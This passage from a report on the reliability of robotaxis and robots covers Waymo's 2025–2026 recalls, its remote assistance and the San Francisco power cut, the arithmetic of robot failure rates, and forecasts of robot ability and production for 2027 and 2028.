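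| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on when and where they drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and procedures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. The software included a rule against obstructing buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off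 to clear the road. The cars had detected the bus and responded correctly at first, but the software wrongly predicted what would happen if they stayed where they were. Any tests done before the new version's release did not catch this error.

Waymo updated every car by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district recorded 19 school bus safety violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The update may have removed one cause of the violations and left others.

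The flood recall began with an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. It had the sensor data it needed to avoid the water but made the wrong decision. Slowing down makes sense for most uncertain hazards, but it doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to make the car lose control.

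Problems on freeways lasted longer. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo changed the software to address both causes and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

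*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. On 10 November, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California banned the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too.

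These failures came in clusters. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one misreads the cones, others may do the same at that spot. An average crash rate doesn't capture this risk. But shared software also lets the company correct a whole fleet in days. Waymo finished the school bus update 18 days after deciding on it.

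### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

When a situation is unclear, the car's software can send a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants. The assistant might say which lane is open or suggest a way round an obstacle, but doesn't normally steer. The software does the driving and can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

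Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week at about that time. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so the service used at most one hour of remote assistance for every 340 miles. This is much less labour than a driver in every car would require, though Waymo also employs people to clean, charge and recover vehicles.

Waymo's staff can help its cars as long as too many don't need help at once. On 20 December 2025, an outage in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and to traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and these arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars stood still at junctions and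 added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

If 500 cars send questions at the same moment, each question takes a minute, and all 70 assistants are free, the last car will wait about seven minutes. Hiring enough assistants for an average day would not prevent this. Waymo said it would instead give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross intersections with fewer confirmations.

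Remote help also can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect. For example, a car that fails to recognise a construction zone won't request help with it. After the spring incidents, Waymo made several changes, including letting assistants do more once a car had entered such a zone.

### Why 95% is far from enough

A robot arm that succeeds 95% of the time would be among the best in most of the tests described so far. If it performs 500 operations in an eight-hour shift, it will fail about 25 times, or once every 19 minutes, and someone has to fix each failure. The chance of a shift with no failures is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in a hundred billion.

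The number of robots that one person can look after is at most

N = T / (n × (1 − p) × m)

where T is the length of the shift, n the number of operations, p the success rate and m the time needed to deal with a failure. With T = 480 minutes, n = 500 and m = 5 minutes:

| Success rate per operation | Failures per shift | Robots per person, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 3 |
| 99% | 5 | 19 |
| 99.9% | 1 every 2 shifts | 192 |
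| 99.99% | 1 every 20 shifts | 1,920 |

In practice the numbers would be lower, because two robots may fail at the same time and one will have to wait. At 95%, a person spends more than two hours of the shift on each robot's failures. Raising the rate to 99% cuts that work by four fifths, even though it looks like a small improvement in a research paper.

The consequences of a failure matter as much as its frequency. Figure reported in June 2025 that its robot could turn a parcel's barcode to face the scanner about 95% of the time, taking around four seconds per parcel. That is about 44 misses an hour. This may be good enough if the conveyor automatically sends missed parcels round again, but a robot that drops a car part into a welding machine may stop the line. A robot that fixes its own mistakes effectively has a higher success rate.

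### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Figure's best-documented factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Its Figure 02 robot, an earlier model than those in the home tests, picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. BMW, which calls the project a pilot, said early that year that one robot worked at a time. The two companies say that by the end of the project the robot had worked ten-hour weekday shifts, run for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars.

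At three parts per car, those figures work out to 30,000 loads, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. The target was 84 seconds. The robot may have been slower in the early months or spent time waiting for the line, so the average doesn't show its top speed. It also doesn't show that the robot could replace a worker at full pace.

Figure also set a target of more than 99% of parts placed correctly and no human interventions in a shift. At the average rate of 72 parts an hour, the robot would handle 720 parts in a ten-hour shift, so a 99% success rate would still allow seven errors. To complete half its shifts without an error, it would need a success rate of about 99.9%. The target of no interventions also doesn't show how many there were.

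Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has a simpler job. It carries plastic crates between mobile robots and conveyors in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which has paid for the service under a contract announced in June 2024. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates there. The robots together averaged around 270 crates per weekday after the contract began, a fairly light load for one person. This paid work is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration, but the crate total doesn't measure how often staff had to step in.

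Far more warehouse robots lack hands than have them. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots carry shelves or carts across mapped floors, while people or other machines pick the items.

Robots are far less reliable in homes. The company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it that month, a person wearing a headset steered it through every chore, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. Unlike Waymo's remote assistance, this kind of remote operation needs one person per robot to provide both its judgement and its movements, so it moves the labour elsewhere without reducing it. Figure's Helix 2.5 worked without anyone steering it, but finished only 56% of its chores.

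### What driving has and robot hands lack

Driving is difficult, but the car's task is narrow. The software controls steering, acceleration and braking, and in normal driving the car should touch only the road. A robot hand has to touch things to be useful, so it can't avoid the contact problems that make hands hard to simulate.

Waymo can also choose where its cars work. In October 2026 its service area in Las Vegas was 24 square miles, according to the company, which adds districts to its maps a few at a time. Waymo can also exclude conditions the software can't handle. It dealt with flood water by keeping the cars off certain roads in certain weather, and with closed lanes by taking them off freeways. A factory can do much the same by putting parts in fixed racks and keeping people out of the way, which helps explain why robots were first used commercially there. A household robot, by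 contrast, has to work in a kitchen even when someone has left a bag on the floor.

Every trip also adds to Waymo's data, including rare events that no one would think to stage. Robot hands have no comparable source of data. Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW covered one task with a few parts, and much of that experience may be of little use for folding a towel.

The largest difference may be what happens when the machine can't continue. A car can usually slow down, pull over and wait for advice. This works often enough that the software can be cautious, though it isn't always safe, as the power cut showed, and stopping in a fast freeway lane can be worse than driving on. A robot arm bolted to a table can also freeze, although anything it is pouring will keep flowing. A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power while it is lifting a pan would make it fall and drop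 the pan.

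## Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Researchers and companies have been predicting for years when robots will be useful, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check them. The dates were too early for hands and factory output, and about right for running.

### Three milestones from surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Four of the tasks require a robot's body: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a 5 km race and wiring a house. A 2016 survey asked about all of these except the wiring, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the dates that the 2016 respondents expected.

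| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2021 | Reliable folding, but speed not established |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with a general-purpose robot | 2026 | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2026 | Feasible |

The race is the clearest success. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor steered itself round a half-marathon course in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the organisers. Its average pace was just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than the human 5 km road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds.

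The laundry forecast was at least four years too early. Sunday Robotics' 99.1% success rate with garments suggests that robots can now fold reliably, but it doesn't show whether the robot folds as fast as shop staff.

Building "any LEGO set" is much harder than the assembly jobs robots have managed so far. GPT-6 Astra joined eight parts into four pairs in 8 of 10 trials. A robot that never corrects a mistake would need a 99.93% chance of placing each piece correctly to have a 50% chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set.

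The 2023 respondents gave all three tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and expected laundry to come first, LEGO second and the race last. The race actually came first, probably because a robot can practise running in simulation, while folding and assembly depend on contact that simulators reproduce poorly. Wiring a new house was one of only six tasks they expected to take more than ten years.

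The 2016 respondents' forecasts were too late for other kinds of work. The survey expected simple Python programming and good answers to open-ended factual questions in 2026, but Asterisk dates the first to 2021 and the second to 2022. Moving every forecast in the same direction to correct for past errors will therefore make some of them less accurate.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked the other half for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers put the date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

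### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a list of predictions with dates attached, which he reviews each January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic at the time.

In July 2026 he settled seven more predictions early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In three of them, he had written that the following would not happen before 2028:

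- a robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing
- a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house
- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities

Brooks sees no convincing demonstration of the first two. On taxis, he expected Waymo to double from five major cities to ten in 2026, and thought a fivefold increase to 50 in 2027 was implausible. Waymo had already reached 15 cities by November, but it would still have to more than triple to reach 50 in 2027.

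These results show that Brooks was rarely too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens early. For example, the prediction that no robot will help an elderly person out of bed before 2028 will count as correct even if no robot ever does. His prediction that dexterous robot hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040 is more informative because it also sets a latest date.

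In January, Brooks also listed reasons to doubt humanoid companies, some of which were soon out of date. He wrote that their robots had done no practical work and that their videos showed no robot using several fingers dexterously. By November, Figure's robots had completed 237 chores in unfamiliar homes, and a robot running Nvidia's GR00T 2 had used many-jointed hands to install computer memory. Neither result meets his stricter test, which requires a hand to find objects by touch or handle several small ones at once.

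### Production targets

Companies have built far fewer humanoid robots than they planned. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted Tesla would reach that number but was confident it would build several thousand. A year later, he said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

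Chinese companies have built more. Unitree said it shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and AgiBot said it had built its 5,000th robot by that December. Many humanoids go to laboratories, schools and shows, so shipments are a poor measure of how many are used for work.

The most ambitious claims are hard to reconcile with these numbers. Brooks cites a chief executive who expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, roughly a thousand times as many as the whole industry shipped in 2025, as estimated by the research firm Omdia. Brooks calculates that the total number of SpaceX Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid output would grow fivefold in five years.

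Current company plans include:

- **Tesla:** Musk said in January 2026 that the company would probably sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. He also plans a production line in California that could eventually build a million a year.
- **Figure:** In March 2025 the company said its first production line could build up to 12,000 robots a year, and it aimed for 100,000 within four years. Four years at 12,000 would give only 48,000, so the plan depends on further expansion.
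- **1X:** In December 2025 the company agreed to make up to 10,000 humanoids available to businesses owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030.

### Current forecasts of what robots will do

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household on its own was five years, or about 2030. He expects progress to speed up once robots are useful enough to deploy, because they can then learn from their work.

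| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | September 2025 | A robot can run a household by about 2030 | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Laundry and LEGO milestones feasible by 2033 | At least 50% each |
| Brooks | 2018, kept in July 2026 | No product that can get around almost any American home before 2030, even an expensive one | None |
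| Brooks | Early 2025, kept in January 2026 | Robot hands in practical use stay far worse than human hands beyond 2036 | None |

Levine and Brooks disagree mainly about robot hands. If Brooks is right, a robot in 2030 may still run a household where nothing requires much dexterity, but it would struggle with buttons, tangled cables and a jar at the back of a cupboard. Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Levine's company sells models that learn from data, while Brooks's company, Robust AI, makes mobile warehouse robots without humanoid bodies.

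All four forecasts are about ability, and none includes a failure rate, although that largely determines whether a robot can work unattended. The production plans don't include one either, so a company could meet its target with robots that need constant help.

Forecasting platforms don't fill this gap. The best-known question on Metaculus is about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and it must also pass several tests that don't involve a robot. The community's date is therefore not a forecast for robots alone.

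### Extrapolating the robot-arm scores

A forecast from a trend can be more precise than an expert's judgement without being better. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the best progress score on real arms doubled every 53.9 days from July 2026 and reached 48.4% in October. At that rate it would pass 100% about 56 days later, in early December, so the exponential trend cannot continue beyond then.

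A common remedy is to fit a straight line to the log-odds of the score S:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = a + bt

The odds, S / (1 − S), are the ratio of what the model achieved to what it missed. They can keep doubling without S ever reaching 100%. Extrapolating back from 48.4% at the published rate gives a score of about 14% in early July. On a straight line through the log-odds of those two scores, the odds double every 38 days.

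The highest achievable average may be below 100%. One of the six tasks was to stand bottles upright, which was unusually hard because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt. Models stood one bottle up in 6 of 180 trials and never managed two. If they scored 0% on this task and 100% on the other five, their average would be 83%.

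| Date | Exponential | Log-odds, ceiling of 100% | Log-odds, ceiling of 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2026 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| End of 2026 | 134% | 80% | 73% |
| End of March 2027 | 425% | 95% | 81% |
| End of 2027 | impossible | over 99.9% | 83% |

All three curves pass through the same two points, so the data can't show which is right. The last two differ little at the end of 2026 but imply very different reliability a year later. Robots would almost never fail at these tasks with the first ceiling, but would still fail at one of the six every time with the second.

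Four months is also too short to separate a lasting trend from a single jump. The weaker models closed their grippers on nothing in up to 64% of attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones. Because the number of actions was limited, a model that wasted fewer of them on empty grasps could get much further, but that improvement can happen only once. The fit also uses few data points, and Leet and colleagues found that the doubling time ranged from 44 to 61 days depending on which point they left out.

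Later results are mixed. In the ManipScope tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76.4% of trials and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 75.7%. If the odds of success had doubled every 38 days, the successor would have reached about 93%. The comparison is imperfect because ManipScope counts complete successes in simulation, and a company's next model does not necessarily set a record.

Progress on RoboDojo was much faster than the trend. HexaShell's preview version averaged about 45% outside the open tasks in late October, and the version listed on 1 December scored 87.5%, so the odds of success rose more than eightfold in five weeks. Better software and practice on known tasks can produce gains like this without a better model. The evidence since October therefore supports rapid progress on fixed benchmarks, but not a steady doubling for robots in general.

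### Why progress could stay fast

Robots now benefit from models that companies develop for other purposes. GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo by more than 20 percentage points, and nobody had to record a robot to achieve this. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best rate of completing stages doubled every 45 days and the lowest cost per stage halved every 23 days. They call both estimates exploratory because the first rests on four records and the second on three. If the cost trend continued to the end of 2027, a stage that cost 38 cents in September 2026 would cost less than a millionth of a dollar, which is absurd. But even a tenfold reduction would make many slow, expensive demonstrations practical.

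The second reason is human video, which companies can collect from thousands of people at once without building a robot for each of them. Pretraining on it raised Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%, and Nvidia reported a smaller gain from adding more of it. It is unclear whether the next tenfold increase in video will help as much as the last.

AI-written code may matter most over the next two years because it speeds up the other work. Agents already write control programs, build simulations and revise training code between trials. A change to the software around Astra more than doubled its RoboDojo success rate, and such changes take days, while designing a new robot takes months. Jia and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.6 also suggests a way to avoid Astra's slowness by having an expensive model solve a task many times and a cheaper one learn from its successes.

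### Why useful robots could take longer

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. His main concern is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot training data consists of images and joint positions.

The bowl-stacking test supports part of this argument, because the robot had to use an action to lift each bowl and check its grip, which a person with a sense of touch would not need to do. Vision can replace touch when a robot can pause to check, but it is less useful for catching a slipping glass or finding a key in a bag.

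Hardware will limit some robots before their models do. Leet and colleagues dealt with sagging arms, drifting calibration and motors that overheated while a model was processing. Simple arms can last for years. Brooks mentions that one of his company's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, equivalent to four years without a break. There is much less evidence about how long hands with many small joints last, and a home robot will also have to survive water, crumbs and falls.

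Rare failures also take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in n attempts, testers need about 3n attempts without a failure. For a three-minute chore:

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 hours |

A company with a hundred robots could finish the last test in about a week of continuous work. But each major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier trials, as Waymo's school bus problem showed. The tests also have to cover homes with different furniture, pets and children. Faster AI progress doesn't remove this work and may add to it by changing the software more often.

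Safety approval is harder for humanoids because they could fall on someone if the stop button required on industrial robots cut their power. Brooks's company solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that made an unpowered motor act as a brake, but Brooks says nobody has invented an equivalent for robots on legs. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these may be too weak to help an elderly person stand. Wheeled robots avoid much of the problem, so factories and homes without stairs may get useful wheeled robots first.

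Brooks adds in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. This is a good reason to expect slow progress if robots need a new kind of skin or a new way to balance, but it matters less for systems like Helix 2.5 and GR00T 2, which mostly apply existing ideas to more data. AI may also speed up research, so past timescales are an uncertain guide.

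### Expectations for the end of 2027 and 2028

The probabilities below are the writer's inferences from this evidence, not published forecasts. Each is the chance that the event will happen by the end of the year shown, except in the last row, which covers shipments during that year.

| Event | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | | |
| An agent that follows RoboDojo's November 2026 rules scores at least 95% outside the open tasks | 85% | 95% |
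| A team completes at least 75% of hidden trials in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, with tasks about as hard as in 2026 | 65% | 85% |
| A company repeats Figure's 30-home test and completes at least 85% of trials | 65% | 85% |
| A general-purpose robot assembles unfamiliar LEGO sets of at least 500 pieces in 8 of 10 attempts, without help | 30% | 60% |
| **Reliability** | | |
| Outside testers choose the homes and chores, and a robot completes at least 80% without help | 20% | 45% |
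| A company documents 10,000 hours of paid work by robot hands or grippers under learned control, with less than one human intervention per 1,000 operations | 35% | 65% |
| The public can buy a robot that completes at least 95% of ordinary chores in an outside test, with no remote operator | 7% | 25% |
| **Numbers deployed** | | |
| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 4% | 30% |
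| Companies ship more than 100,000 humanoids worldwide in the year | 55% | 80% |

The benchmark forecasts are high because the best systems are already close to the thresholds. HexaShell would reach 95% by eliminating about 60% of its remaining failures. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, IF1001's versions together solved 79.5% of the public scenes, so a system that could pick the right version for each scene in advance would already pass.

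An 85% success rate in Figure's test would require roughly 96% success with each towel and 99% with each toy. Sunday's robot has been about that reliable with garments, though not in Figure's test. The LEGO forecast has a lower probability because a single misplaced piece can spoil hundreds of later steps, and a robot has to detect the error while it can still undo it.

The estimates are much lower when outsiders choose the chores. Figure tested three chores it had trained for, while an ordinary home adds wet dishes, stuck drawers and objects that nobody recorded. Paid work is more likely to become reliable first because the employer can fix the position of the parts and choose a job that suits the robot. The documentation requirement also lowers that estimate, since companies may reach the target without publishing their interventions.

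A home robot that passes the 95% test by the end of 2027 would surprise Brooks and probably Levine. It would also have to be on sale by then, which leaves little time for safety testing even if a laboratory model worked by mid-2027. Tesla could still meet Musk's target of public sales in 2027 with a much less capable robot.

Shipments could pass 100,000 without any of this. They were about 13,000 in 2025, so they would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to reach that number in 2027. That is possible from such a small base, particularly if schools, laboratories and entertainment companies keep buying robots that don't need to complete chores.
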